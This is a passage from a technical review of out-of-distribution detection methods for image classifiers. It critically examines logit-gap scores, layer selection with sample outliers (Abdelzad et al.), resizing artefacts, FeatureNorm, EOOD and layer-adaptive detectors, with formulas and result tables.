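$$S_{\text{gap}}(x)=z_{(1)}-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}z_{(j)} .$$

The cutoff $N$ excludes the least likely classes, whose logits hardly differ between ID images and outliers. Liang and colleagues set $N$ to a fifth of the number of classes, or choose it with artificial outliers made by mixing ID features and adding noise. On the near outliers for CIFAR-10, the score reached an AUROC of 88.9%, slightly higher than softmax.

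They motivate the gap partly by the fact that softmax ignores the absolute size of the logits, but adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the gap either, so $(5,0)$ and $(7,2)$ both score 5. The gap does retain the size of the differences between logits, which softmax compresses once one class dominates. Their theorem that the gap produces no more false positives than softmax requires a temperature above $2(K-1)$ for $K$ classes, or 1,998 for ImageNet-1K. At such temperatures softmax ranks inputs almost exactly as the gap over all classes does, so we can learn little from the theorem about softmax as people normally use it.

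The gap's advantage was clearer with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its logits measure how similar an image is to each class name. With ImageNet-1K as ID and three sets of new classes as outliers, the average AUROC was 77.2% for softmax, 74.8% for energy and 79.2% for the gap. After CLIP was lightly tuned on one image per class, adding the gap score raised the AUROC on new classes from 74.8% to 77.0%. On known classes with a changed appearance, such as sketches, it raised the AUROC only from 72.4% to 73.1%. A sketch of a dog still contains evidence for the class "dog", so a score that measures class evidence is less able to distinguish it from ID images.

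## Searching for the best layer with a sample of outliers

A direct way to find a better layer is to test every layer on a sample of outliers and keep the one that works best. Abdelzad and colleagues proposed this in 2019 and called the selected layer the *optimal OOD discernment layer*. They fitted the detector to in-distribution (ID) data alone and used the outliers only to choose the layer.

### One region instead of ten clusters

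They hypothesise that some layer inside the classifier represents the whole training distribution as a single region, with outliers outside it. The penultimate layer does not, because training pulls the classes apart. They illustrate the difference with UMAP, which plots high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. In their plot of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's penultimate features, the ID test images form ten small clusters and the Tiny ImageNet outliers form one large cluster. Adding LSUN as a second outlier set makes the ID images and the outliers much harder to separate. In the plot of a well-chosen hidden layer, the ID images form one compact group and the outliers lie around it.

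Abdelzad and colleagues suggest that late layers respond to what is specific to each class, while earlier layers respond to what the whole dataset has in common. That is plausible, but a detector does not need a single region. A one-class support vector machine usually measures similarity with the Gaussian kernel

$$K(h,h')=\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert h-h'\rVert_2^2\right),$$

and with a large enough $\gamma$ it can draw a separate boundary around each of ten clusters. What matters is whether outliers fall inside the boundaries. A UMAP drawing is weak evidence about this, because it can distort distances.

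The paper also claims that logits are unsuitable for separating ID inputs from outliers, and cites two of the four drawings as proof. But those two show the chosen hidden layer, the other two show the penultimate layer, and none shows the logits. Any support for the claim has to come from the results of detectors that use the logits.

### The search

For each layer in turn, the algorithm does the following:

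1. It runs the training images through the network and records the layer's output. For a convolutional layer, it takes the mean absolute activation of each channel.
2. It fits a one-class support vector machine to these features.
3. It scores the ID test images and one set of sample outliers.
4. It computes the detection error, which is the average of the two error rates when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

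It then returns the layer with the smallest detection error. Since the detector always rejects 5% of ID images, the detection error is

$$\tfrac12\,(5\%)+\tfrac12\,\text{FPR95}=2.5\%+\tfrac12\,\text{FPR95},$$

so the search selects the layer with the lowest FPR95.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a network has five layers, and we have two sets of sample outliers, one of scenes and one of unfamiliar animals:

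| Layer | Detection error on scenes (invented) | Detection error on animals (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 25.0% |

A search that uses the scenes as sample outliers selects layer 3, which accepts only 10% of them. If the outliers in actual use are animals, layer 3 accepts 70% of them, whereas layer 5 would have accepted 45%, but a user who has only the scenes cannot measure this difference.

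Fitting the detector does not require OOD samples, but choosing its layer does, even though the abstract states that the approach does not need access to them. Abdelzad and colleagues defend choosing the layer this way by arguing that the outlier set hardly affects which layer performs best.

### Networks and chosen layers

They tested the method on five networks, including VGG-16 (an older convolutional network without shortcut connections) and ResNet-44 (a ResNet for 32-pixel images).

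| Training data | Network | Test accuracy | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | 99.2% | Second convolutional layer |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.6% | Second convolutional layer |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-44 | 92.0% | Thirteenth residual layer |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 70.5% | First max-pooling layer |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-44 | 69.2% | Ninth residual layer |

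The outliers for the search came from Tiny ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. Each network's chosen layer stayed the same in all later tests.

The paper describes the chosen layer as "always one of the low-level layers". This is true of VGG-16, where the first pooling layer comes right after the second of 13 convolutional layers, but doubtful for the ResNets. A ResNet-44 has 21 residual blocks of two convolutional layers each, plus an initial convolutional layer and a final linear layer. If a "residual layer" is a block, the thirteenth is 62% of the way through the blocks and the ninth is 43% of the way, both in the second of the network's three groups. The thirteenth would be early only if the paper counts single convolutional layers. So the best layers for the ResNets seem to be near the middle of the network rather than the beginning.

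### Results

Abdelzad and colleagues compared their detector with the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN. ODIN also uses the maximum softmax probability, but first divides the logits by a large temperature, here 1,000, and makes a small change to the image. This change, called input preprocessing, is

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x\log\max_c p_c(x)\bigr).$$

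The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows how each pixel value affects the network's confidence in its predicted class. The two minus signs cancel, so every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence. This helps detection if the confidence rises more for ID images than for outliers.

The table gives the FPR95. ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance use preprocessing. The last two columns show the results for the chosen layer with and without preprocessing.

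| Network | Outliers | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Chosen layer, with | Chosen layer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | Tiny ImageNet | 36.15% | 19.88% | 68.38% | 5.47% | 7.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | SVHN | 21.17% | 9.75% | 16.91% | 4.44% | 4.44% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 35.53% | 32.96% | 31.76% | 15.89% | 25.60% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | SVHN | 28.35% | 23.66% | 29.58% | 8.46% | 8.46% |
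| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 | Tiny ImageNet | 63.39% | 44.09% | 79.70% | 13.65% | 20.45% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 | SVHN | 58.13% | 19.94% | 12.76% | 11.35% | 12.15% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 63.56% | 50.66% | 57.70% | 21.90% | 51.87% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | SVHN | 65.49% | 45.32% | 49.46% | 22.23% | 22.23% |

The chosen layer has the lowest FPR95 in every row with preprocessing. Without preprocessing, it does slightly worse than ODIN on Tiny ImageNet with the CIFAR-100 VGG-16. It detects all images of random noise, on which softmax sometimes does much worse than chance. On MNIST, it accepts 0.42% of the clothing pictures, compared with 6.77% for softmax.

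One of the closest competing methods in the supplement runs the network 100 times with different units randomly switched off and measures how much the predictions disagree. On the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the outliers, this method had a higher AUROC than the chosen layer without preprocessing (94.7% vs. 92.5%) but a worse FPR95 (28.0% vs. 22.2%).

Preprocessing makes a large difference in some rows, but it depends more on outliers than the layer search does. For each outlier set, Abdelzad and colleagues tried twelve values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.2 and chose the one with the lowest FPR95 on a random fifth of that set. A user who doesn't know what outliers to expect cannot do this. The last column, which omits preprocessing, is therefore the better guide to performance in practice, and the fairest comparison is with baselines that also omit it. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet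 with Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 without preprocessing was 29.75% for ODIN, 81.25% for the Mahalanobis distance and 7.93% for the chosen layer.

### How much of the gain comes from the layer?

The results table doesn't show whether the choice of layer improved detection, because the detectors differ in their scores as well as their layers. A one-class support vector machine on a hidden layer did better than softmax, but the same machine on the penultimate layer might have too. The paper compares layers using the same score only in its plots of detection error across the residual layers of the CIFAR-10 ResNet. In those plots, the error is lowest at layer 13, which supports the choice of layer for that network.

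Abdelzad and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance on the logits instead of the penultimate features, which makes it a weaker baseline here than its name suggests. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay, part of the same group, later found this version to be unstable in *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches* (2020). They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST with each of seven optimisers, the rules that update the weights during training. The networks had similar accuracies, between 95.6% and 97.1%, but the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on random noise varied widely. It was much better than softmax's with stochastic gradient descent and worse with Adamax.

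This may help to explain the 68.38% in the first row. The ResNets in the 2019 paper were trained with a third optimiser, Adam, and the VGG-16 networks with stochastic gradient descent. The Mahalanobis distance did much better on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 (31.76%), but the two networks also differ in architecture, so the optimiser is only one possible cause.

In the 2020 experiments, results also varied between networks that differed only in their random initial weights. Across five MNIST networks trained with Adam, the FPR95 of softmax on Fashion-MNIST ranged from 7.5% to 16.5%. The 2019 paper gives one result per setting, so its smaller differences mean little, but the drop from 36% to 8% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet is probably too large to be chance.

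### Artefacts in the resized outliers

Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images are larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink them for a CIFAR network. Shrinking a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels on each side turns each 8 by 8 square of pixels into one. A better method averages the whole square, while nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one of the 64 pixels and simple linear interpolation blends only the closest four. With these two methods, adjacent pixels in the small image come from separate spots in the original, without smoothing between them. The resulting noise is called aliasing, and CIFAR's own images have less of it.

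*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, also supplied 32-pixel versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN that became standard outlier sets. *CSI* (2020), a paper on another detector, showed that these versions are easy to recognise without any neural network. Its test adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values,

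$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal N}(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

where $\mathcal N$ contains all pairs of neighbours, and scores an image by how far this total lies from the average for the training images. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the AUROCs were:

| Outliers | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, standard resized version | 95.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, standard resized version | 90.5% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |
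| LSUN, properly resized | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, properly resized | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |

The properly resized sets contain different photographs from the standard ones, but the fall to around chance would be hard to explain without the resizing. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also reports unintended artefacts in the standard versions.

It is less certain how much this affects the search for a layer. Abdelzad and colleagues shrank the Tiny ImageNet images themselves and do not name the interpolation they used. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) say in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* that it was linear interpolation, which they found leaves severe aliasing that makes outliers easy to detect. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compared versions of LSUN resized with several interpolations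 and judged the nearest-neighbour version the most similar to the standard one. It also expected nearest-neighbour interpolation to produce the most aliasing, and noted that existing detectors have unusually low FPRs on such images.

Aliasing could affect the choice of layer as well as the scores. Wang and colleagues observed that detectors on early layers of a VGG-16 react mainly to colour and texture, and those on late layers to objects and scenes. Aliasing adds noise between neighbouring pixels, which is a kind of texture, so a search with aliased outliers may favour an earlier layer than a search with clean images of the same scenes.

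### Does the outlier set affect the choice?

The main evidence that the best layer doesn't depend on the choice of outliers comes from the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Abdelzad and colleagues repeated the search with Tiny ImageNet, LSUN, iSUN and SVHN, and layer 13 was best each time. These results are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the first three sets all consist of shrunken photographs and may share the same artefacts. The SVHN result is stronger evidence because its images are already 32 by 32 pixels, so resizing cannot explain why layer 13 detects them well.

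Still, SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in simple pixel statistics, since the smoothness score separates the two with an AUROC of 85.9%. All four outlier sets may therefore have favoured a layer that responds to such statistics. An outlier set that matches CIFAR-10 in smoothness would be a stricter test, and CIFAR-100 is an obvious candidate. Abdelzad and colleagues trained networks on both CIFAR datasets but used neither as outliers for the other. Tiny ImageNet counts as near-OOD in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but an aliased version could be much easier to detect. The paper therefore leaves open whether layer 13 can detect new kinds of object in otherwise similar pictures.

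The four searches also used only one network. In Wang and colleagues' VGG-16, the fifth layer was best for SVHN and the last was best for LSUN.

### Choosing and testing on the same outliers

Tiny ImageNet and the ID test images served both to choose the layers for the CIFAR networks and to evaluate those networks. Such overlap can inflate results, but chance contributes little with this many images. If the true FPR95 is 8%, the standard error with 10,000 outliers is about 0.3 percentage points. Even if all 21 residual blocks were equally good, the block with the lowest measured FPR95 would look only about half a percentage point better than it was.

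The larger problem is that the chosen layer may suit the sample outliers and not others. More images from the same set would not reveal this. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, studied the problem for detectors in general. The usual evaluation uses the same outlier set to adjust a detector and to test it. They adjusted each detector on one outlier set and tested it on another, rotating through all combinations. Across 46 pairs and 308 triplets of datasets, they found that the usual evaluation is overly optimistic.

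The same procedure works for choosing a layer. In the invented example, choosing on the scenes gives layer 3, which has a detection error of 37.5% on the animals. Choosing on the animals gives layer 5, which has a detection error of 22.5% on the scenes, so the average is 30%. Using each set for both choosing and testing would have given errors of 7.5% and 25%, an average of 16.25%.

A search over 21 layers has less freedom to overfit than a classifier trained on the sample outliers, since it can only pick a number from 1 to 21, but that number can still matter a great deal. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) set the parameters of several recent detectors with different outlier sets from the OpenOOD benchmark. A detector's FPR95 varied so much with the outlier set used for tuning that the ranking of the detectors could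 change. They did not study the choice of layer, but a layer number is also a parameter that people tune on sample outliers. To avoid the problem, they propose treating some of the training classes as artificial outliers.

### A re-test with a separate selection set

Wang and colleagues tested the chosen-layer method as a baseline for their own detector. They selected the layer with iSUN, tested it on five other outlier sets, and shrank the images with Lanczos interpolation, which causes less aliasing. The table gives the FPR95 for ResNet-34 on four of the five sets:

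| Training data | Outliers | Softmax | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 33.2% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 66.6% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 51.6% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 62.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 58.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 55.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 62.6% | 40.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the chosen layer still did better than softmax, but by much less than in the original paper. On CIFAR-100, it accepted almost all LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images, but still did better than softmax on SVHN and Textures. Averaged over all five outlier sets, it did better than softmax with VGG-16 and ResNet-34 on both training sets. With DenseNet-100, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, it did worse on both.

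Cleaner resizing cannot be the only reason for the weaker results. SVHN needs no resizing, yet the FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 42.8% here and 4.4% in the original. Softmax also did much worse on SVHN than in the original (66.6% vs. 21.2%), so the networks evidently differed. Wang and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak baseline, since they were proposing a competing method.

They attribute the failures to differences in complexity between iSUN and the test outliers. If so, a layer chosen with iSUN's scenes should work well on LSUN, which also contains scenes, and less well on simpler images such as textures. The CIFAR-100 ResNet showed the opposite pattern. Therefore, even sample outliers that look similar to the test outliers do not guarantee a good choice of layer.

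Their measurements on VGG-16 also allow a comparison of layers using the same score. They fitted a one-class support vector machine at each of 13 layers of the CIFAR-10 network and tested it on the five outlier sets mixed together. The FPR95 was 84% at the second layer, 62% at the third and 37% at the last. If their numbering follows the convolutional layers, the second layer is the one Abdelzad and colleagues had chosen for the same architecture. Abdelzad and colleagues got an FPR95 of at most 26% there on every outlier set they tried.

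## Choosing a layer without real outliers

A search with sample outliers may pick a layer that suits only those samples, and often a user has no samples at all. Guglielmo and Masana needed an oracle to find their best hidden layers. They also report that some layers separated outliers from in-distribution (ID) inputs well but gave the outliers lower energy, the reverse of the usual pattern. To use such a layer, a user also has to know in advance whether high or low energy indicates an outlier.

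Without real outliers, researchers usually choose a layer using pseudo-outliers, which they make by altering training data. NormRatio and EOOD use shuffled training images to choose one block for all inputs. LA-OOD uses altered feature vectors to tune a detector at every layer and then chooses a layer separately for each input.

### FeatureNorm and NormRatio

Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, score an image by how strongly it activates a block. If $z_m$ is the $m$-th of the block's $M$ feature maps, they compute

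$$a_m=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\max\bigl(z_m(i,j),0\bigr)^2},\qquad \text{FeatureNorm}(x;B)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}a_m .$$

For example, a map with the values 3, 0, 4 and −2 has a norm of 5, and one with the values 1, −1, 0 and 0 has a norm of 1. A block with just these two maps has a FeatureNorm of 3. The filters learned to respond to patterns in the training images, so an image without those patterns should activate them less. A low FeatureNorm therefore indicates an outlier.

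To choose the block, Yu and colleagues cut each training image $x_i$ into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces to make a jigsaw image $\hat x_i$. The NormRatio of a block is

$$R(B)=\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\frac{\text{FeatureNorm}(x_i;B)}{\text{FeatureNorm}(\hat x_i;B)},$$

and the method selects the block with the largest ratio. Here is an invented example with two blocks and two training images:

| Block | Image 1: original and jigsaw | Image 2: original and jigsaw | NormRatio |
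|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 8 | 5 and 4 | 1.25 |
| B | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5 | 1.20 |

The method selects block A, although block B is the better choice here. A detector applies one threshold to all images. A threshold of 5.5 separates the originals from the jigsaws at block B, but no threshold does so at block A, because the jigsaw of image 1 has a higher norm there than the original of image 2. NormRatio compares each image only with its own jigsaw, so it does not account for how much the norm varies from one image to another.

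This weakness did not lead to a bad choice in the networks for which Yu and colleagues plotted every block, since the block with the largest NormRatio also detected real outliers best. The next table lists the selected blocks, with ratios from the paper's 2023 supplement. The blocks here are smaller than the four blocks of ResNet-18 described earlier, because each residual block counts separately, as does each convolutional layer in VGG networks. WideResNet-28 is a ResNet with many more channels per layer, and MobileNetV3 is a compact network designed for phones.

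| Training data | Network | Selected block | Its NormRatio | NormRatio of the last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 7th of 8 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 11th of 12 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 6th of 8 | 1.77 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 15th of 16 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 13th of 13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | 17th of 17 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

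All of these blocks are among the last three, whereas Abdelzad and colleagues chose the second convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 VGG-16. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the choice was the same in all five training runs.

In most of the networks, the early blocks have ratios below 1, so jigsaws activate them more than the originals do. This is probably because the cuts between pieces create edges, which early filters respond to. In the first block of WideResNet-28, the ratio was 0.96 for 2 by 2 puzzles, 0.83 for 3 by 3 and 0.74 for 9 by 9. For images turned upside down, which have no cuts, it was 1.00.

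### How well the selected block detects outliers

Yu and colleagues tested FeatureNorm on six outlier sets for CIFAR-10, including a cropped and a resized version of LSUN. These are the FPR95 values next to those of the energy score:

| Outliers | ResNet-18: energy | ResNet-18: FeatureNorm | WideResNet-28: energy | WideResNet-28: FeatureNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 30.47% | 7.13% | 33.11% | 3.83% |
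| Textures | 45.83% | 31.18% | 46.06% | 14.23% |
| LSUN, cropped | 7.21% | 0.07% | 5.86% | 0.32% |
| LSUN, resized | 23.62% | 27.08% | 22.68% | 8.13% |
| iSUN | 27.14% | 26.02% | 25.12% | 5.98% |
| Places365 | 43.67% | 62.54% | 39.08% | 48.69% |
| Average | 29.66% | 25.67% | 28.65% | 13.53% |

FeatureNorm halves the average on WideResNet-28 but does worse than energy on Places365 with both networks. Yu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the complexity of the images. House numbers and textures contain less detail than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they activate few filters in almost every block. The resized LSUN images contain more detail, which activates the edge filters in early blocks, and their norm falls below the norm of ID images only after several deeper blocks. This would explain why the deeper WideResNet-28 detects them better. Places365 is about as complex as CIFAR-10 and differs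 mainly in what the pictures show, which the norm measures poorly.

The same dependence on detail causes false alarms. In examples from an ImageNet network, plain or low-quality ID images also had low norms, and detailed outliers had high norms.

On ImageNet with VGG-16, the average FPR95 was 27.6% for FeatureNorm and 53.5% for energy. The selected block was the last one, so the improvement comes from measuring the norm of the feature maps instead of using the logits, not from avoiding the last block. With ResNet-50, FeatureNorm's FPR95 was 35.5%, worse than ReAct's 31.4%.

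Later work has questioned the norm itself. FeatureNorm sets negative activations to zero, so it ignores how strongly an image suppresses a filter. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) proposes a "negative-aware" norm that also measures suppression. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that feature norms in some pretrained models violate the basic assumption of norm-based detectors that outliers have smaller norms.

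### Why the last block's norm can mislead

In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SVHN images have low norms in every block except the last, where they overlap with ID images. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the way the last block's features enter the logits. Without the offset, the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c=\lVert h\rVert_2\,\lVert w_c\rVert_2\cos\theta_c ,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the penultimate vector $h$ and the class's weight vector. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, a longer $h$ brings the probability of the correct class closer to 1 and lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps increasing the norm of the last features. This accounts for large norms on training images, but outliers could still have small ones.

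Batch normalisation may be what inflates the outliers' norms. It is a standard operation that rescales each channel to

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta ,$$

where the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. If a channel has $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.1$ on training images, an outlier with a value of 1 gets a rescaled value of 10 before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply. An ordinary ResNet block normalises after each convolution, and its shortcut connection adds the block's input to the normalised values, so large values go straight into the output. WideResNet-28 normalises before each convolution instead. The convolution's filters then act on the large values, and they should respond weakly to unfamiliar patterns.

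Yu and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 with its order changed to match WideResNet-28's. FeatureNorm's average FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 21.0%. It fell from 62.5% to 49.3% on Places365 but rose from 31.2% to 36.9% on Textures.

Batch normalisation cannot be the whole cause, though. Yu and colleagues' VGG-11 has none, and its NormRatio still peaks two blocks before the end. WideResNet-28 has the favourable order, and its ratio also peaks before the last block. The last block is not always the most harmful one either. In WideResNet-28, adding the last block's norm to that of the selected block raised the FPR95 from 13.5% to 19.4%. Adding the norm of the tenth block, which has the third-largest ratio, raised it further to 31.0%.

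Since $\lVert h\rVert_2$ is a factor in every logit, an inflated norm also affects softmax and energy. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the selected block's norm and left the angles unchanged. The average FPR95 fell for all the combinations they tried:

| Network | Softmax, original | Softmax, norm replaced | Energy, original | Energy, norm replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.6% | 35.6% | 29.7% | 17.6% |
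| WideResNet-28 | 41.5% | 38.4% | 28.7% | 24.0% |
| VGG-11 | 64.8% | 56.6% | 46.5% | 35.4% |

For ResNet-18 and VGG-11, energy with the replaced norm also did better than FeatureNorm alone, which had 25.7% and 39.3% respectively. The angles contain evidence about the class, which FeatureNorm lacks. For WideResNet-28, FeatureNorm alone was still much better.

### Conditional entropy in place of the norm

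Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EOOD*, also select a block with jigsaws but measure how much the block changes the information passing through it. They treat the feature maps $\mathcal B^{(l)}$ of block $l$ as samples from a distribution and estimate its entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. An image's score is the conditional entropy

$$f(x,l)=H\bigl(\mathcal B^{(l-1)}\mid\mathcal B^{(l)}\bigr)=H\bigl(\mathcal B^{(l-1)},\mathcal B^{(l)}\bigr)-H\bigl(\mathcal B^{(l)}\bigr).$$

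Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about a block's input that remains once its output is known. It is low if the input and output are similar and high if the block changes its input a lot. The detector accepts an image as in-distribution if its conditional entropy reaches the threshold.

For the selection, let $d_i=\lvert f(x_i,l)-f(\hat x_i,l)\rvert$ be the gap between a training image and its jigsaw. The conditional entropy ratio of the block is

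$$R^{(l)}=\frac{\tfrac1I\sum_i d_i}{\max_i d_i},$$

and the block with the largest ratio wins. Gaps of 1, 2 and 4 give a ratio of 0.58. Three gaps of 0.01 give a ratio of 1, the highest possible, even if 0.01 is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between images. The ratio therefore measures how equal the gaps are rather than how large. Because it uses absolute values, it also cannot reveal whether jigsaws have lower or higher entropy than the originals, although the detector depends on outliers having lower entropy.

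Even so, in both networks where the paper compares blocks, the ratio was largest at the block that best detected the real outliers: the tenth of 12 in a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10 (0.33) and the twelfth of 16 in a WideResNet-50 for ImageNet (0.08). NormRatio, with the same kind of jigsaw, selects the eleventh block of WideResNet-28, so the choice depends on the score as well as the pseudo-outliers.

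The paper compares EOOD with six other detectors but not with FeatureNorm. Its energy results for CIFAR-10 are identical to those of Yu and colleagues on the four outlier sets below, so the FPR95 values of the two methods are probably comparable:

| Outliers | WideResNet-28: FeatureNorm | WideResNet-28: EOOD | VGG-11: FeatureNorm | VGG-11: EOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.8% | 11.7% | 8.8% | 22.6% |
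| Textures | 14.2% | 22.7% | 24.6% | 34.5% |
| iSUN | 6.0% | 24.6% | 62.8% | 21.5% |
| LSUN, resized | 8.1% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 25.5% |

EOOD is worse than FeatureNorm on house numbers and textures but much better on detailed scenes with VGG-11, the shallower network. EOOD's CIFAR tests leave out Places365, the dataset on which FeatureNorm did worst with the two ResNets.

EOOD also had weaknesses. With a VGG-16 for CIFAR-100, its average FPR95 was 43.4%, compared with 74.0% for energy, but on LSUN it was 78.9% to energy's 54.4%. On the ImageNet WideResNet-50, it did far better than energy on Textures (28.7% vs. 59.1%) and slightly worse on photographs of places (68.3% vs. 66.0%). The paper's text gives relative reductions in FPR95 of 52% and 12% against the second-best method on CIFAR-100, but the figures in its results table imply 40% and 22%.

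Yang, Hou and colleagues also repeated the selection with 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 jigsaws, and the tenth block of WideResNet-28 was selected each time. The number of pieces evidently matters little within this range. We can't tell from this test whether using a different kind of pseudo-outlier would lead to the same choice.

### A separate choice for each input

Wang and colleagues, who had re-tested the search by Abdelzad and colleagues, argue against using one layer for all inputs. Their own detector, LA-OOD (layer-adaptive OOD detection), fits a one-class support vector machine to the averaged channels of every layer. The score at layer $\ell$, $s_\ell(x)$, is the support vector machine's usual score with its sign reversed, so high values indicate an outlier. The final score is the largest one:

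$$s(x)=\max_\ell\, s_\ell(x).$$

The method scores each input at the layer where it looks most unusual. For example, if an image of a plain colour scores 0.3 at the second layer and −0.1 at all later ones, its final score is 0.3. Scores from different layers must have similar scales for this to work, so Wang and colleagues first standardise each layer's features.

The method uses pseudo-outliers to set the kernel width, which determines how closely the boundary follows the training data. *Efficient out-of-distribution detection via layer-adaptive scoring and early stopping* (2024), which presents a successor called ES-OOD, describes the procedure. The procedure finds feature vectors at the edge of the training data and shifts them outwards, in the direction where the density of the data falls fastest. With a good kernel width, the boundary includes the training vectors and excludes the shifted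 ones. The pseudo-outliers are points in feature space, so they need not correspond to any image.

Taking the maximum over more layers creates more chances for a false alarm. If 13 layers each wrongly rejected 5% of ID images, independently of one another, 49% of ID images would be rejected by at least one layer. Accepting 95% overall would require each layer to reject only about 0.4%. In practice, layers tend to make overlapping errors, so the effect is smaller, but the threshold still has to be stricter than for a single layer, which makes subtle outliers harder to detect.

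LA-OOD is not purely post-hoc, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tune the network. They alternate between refitting the detectors and adjusting the network's weights to minimise

$$\text{classification loss}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\operatorname{Ave}_{\ell}\,Q_\ell,\qquad Q_\ell=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(h_i,h_j),$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and $Q_\ell$ uses the training features $h_i$ at layer $\ell$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ of that layer's detector. It is unclear why the second term should help. With the $\alpha$ values fixed, it falls when training features become less similar, whereas a tight boundary would seem to need features that lie close together. The paper reports no results without this step, so its contribution is unknown.

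LA-OOD had the lowest average FPR95 of the five detectors tested in all six combinations of network and training set. The results for DenseNet-100 show where the improvement came from:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10: softmax | CIFAR-10: LA-OOD | CIFAR-100: softmax | CIFAR-100: LA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 26.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 35.1% | 43.7% | 55.2% | 62.8% |
| SVHN | 36.3% | 9.4% | 51.7% | 32.9% |
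| Textures | 39.6% | 12.0% | 73.1% | 30.7% |
| Plain colours | 16.1% | 0.2% | 44.9% | 2.8% |
| Average | 30.7% | 23.4% | 57.5% | 40.4% |

LA-OOD improved detection of the three simpler sets and worsened detection of the two more complex ones, so its average advantage depends on how many simple sets the test includes. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, however, LA-OOD did better than softmax on all five sets.

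The maximum also did better than any single layer of VGG-16 when Wang and colleagues mixed all five outlier sets. Its FPR95 was 28% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on CIFAR-100, compared with 37% and 65% for the best single layer. This is a strong result because finding the best single layer required the test outliers.

### Stopping early

ES-OOD uses the same maximum but can also end the computation before the last layer. It standardises each layer's score with the mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of the training scores and converts it to

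$$P_\ell(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_\ell(x)-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right).$$

$P_\ell$ is the estimated share of training images with a lower score, although the paper calls it the probability that the input is an outlier. A layer adds one outlier vote when $P_\ell$ exceeds 0.99, and the network stops after $k$ votes. If the training scores are normally distributed, about 1% of ID images receive a vote at any given layer, and requiring several votes keeps these from adding up to many false alarms.

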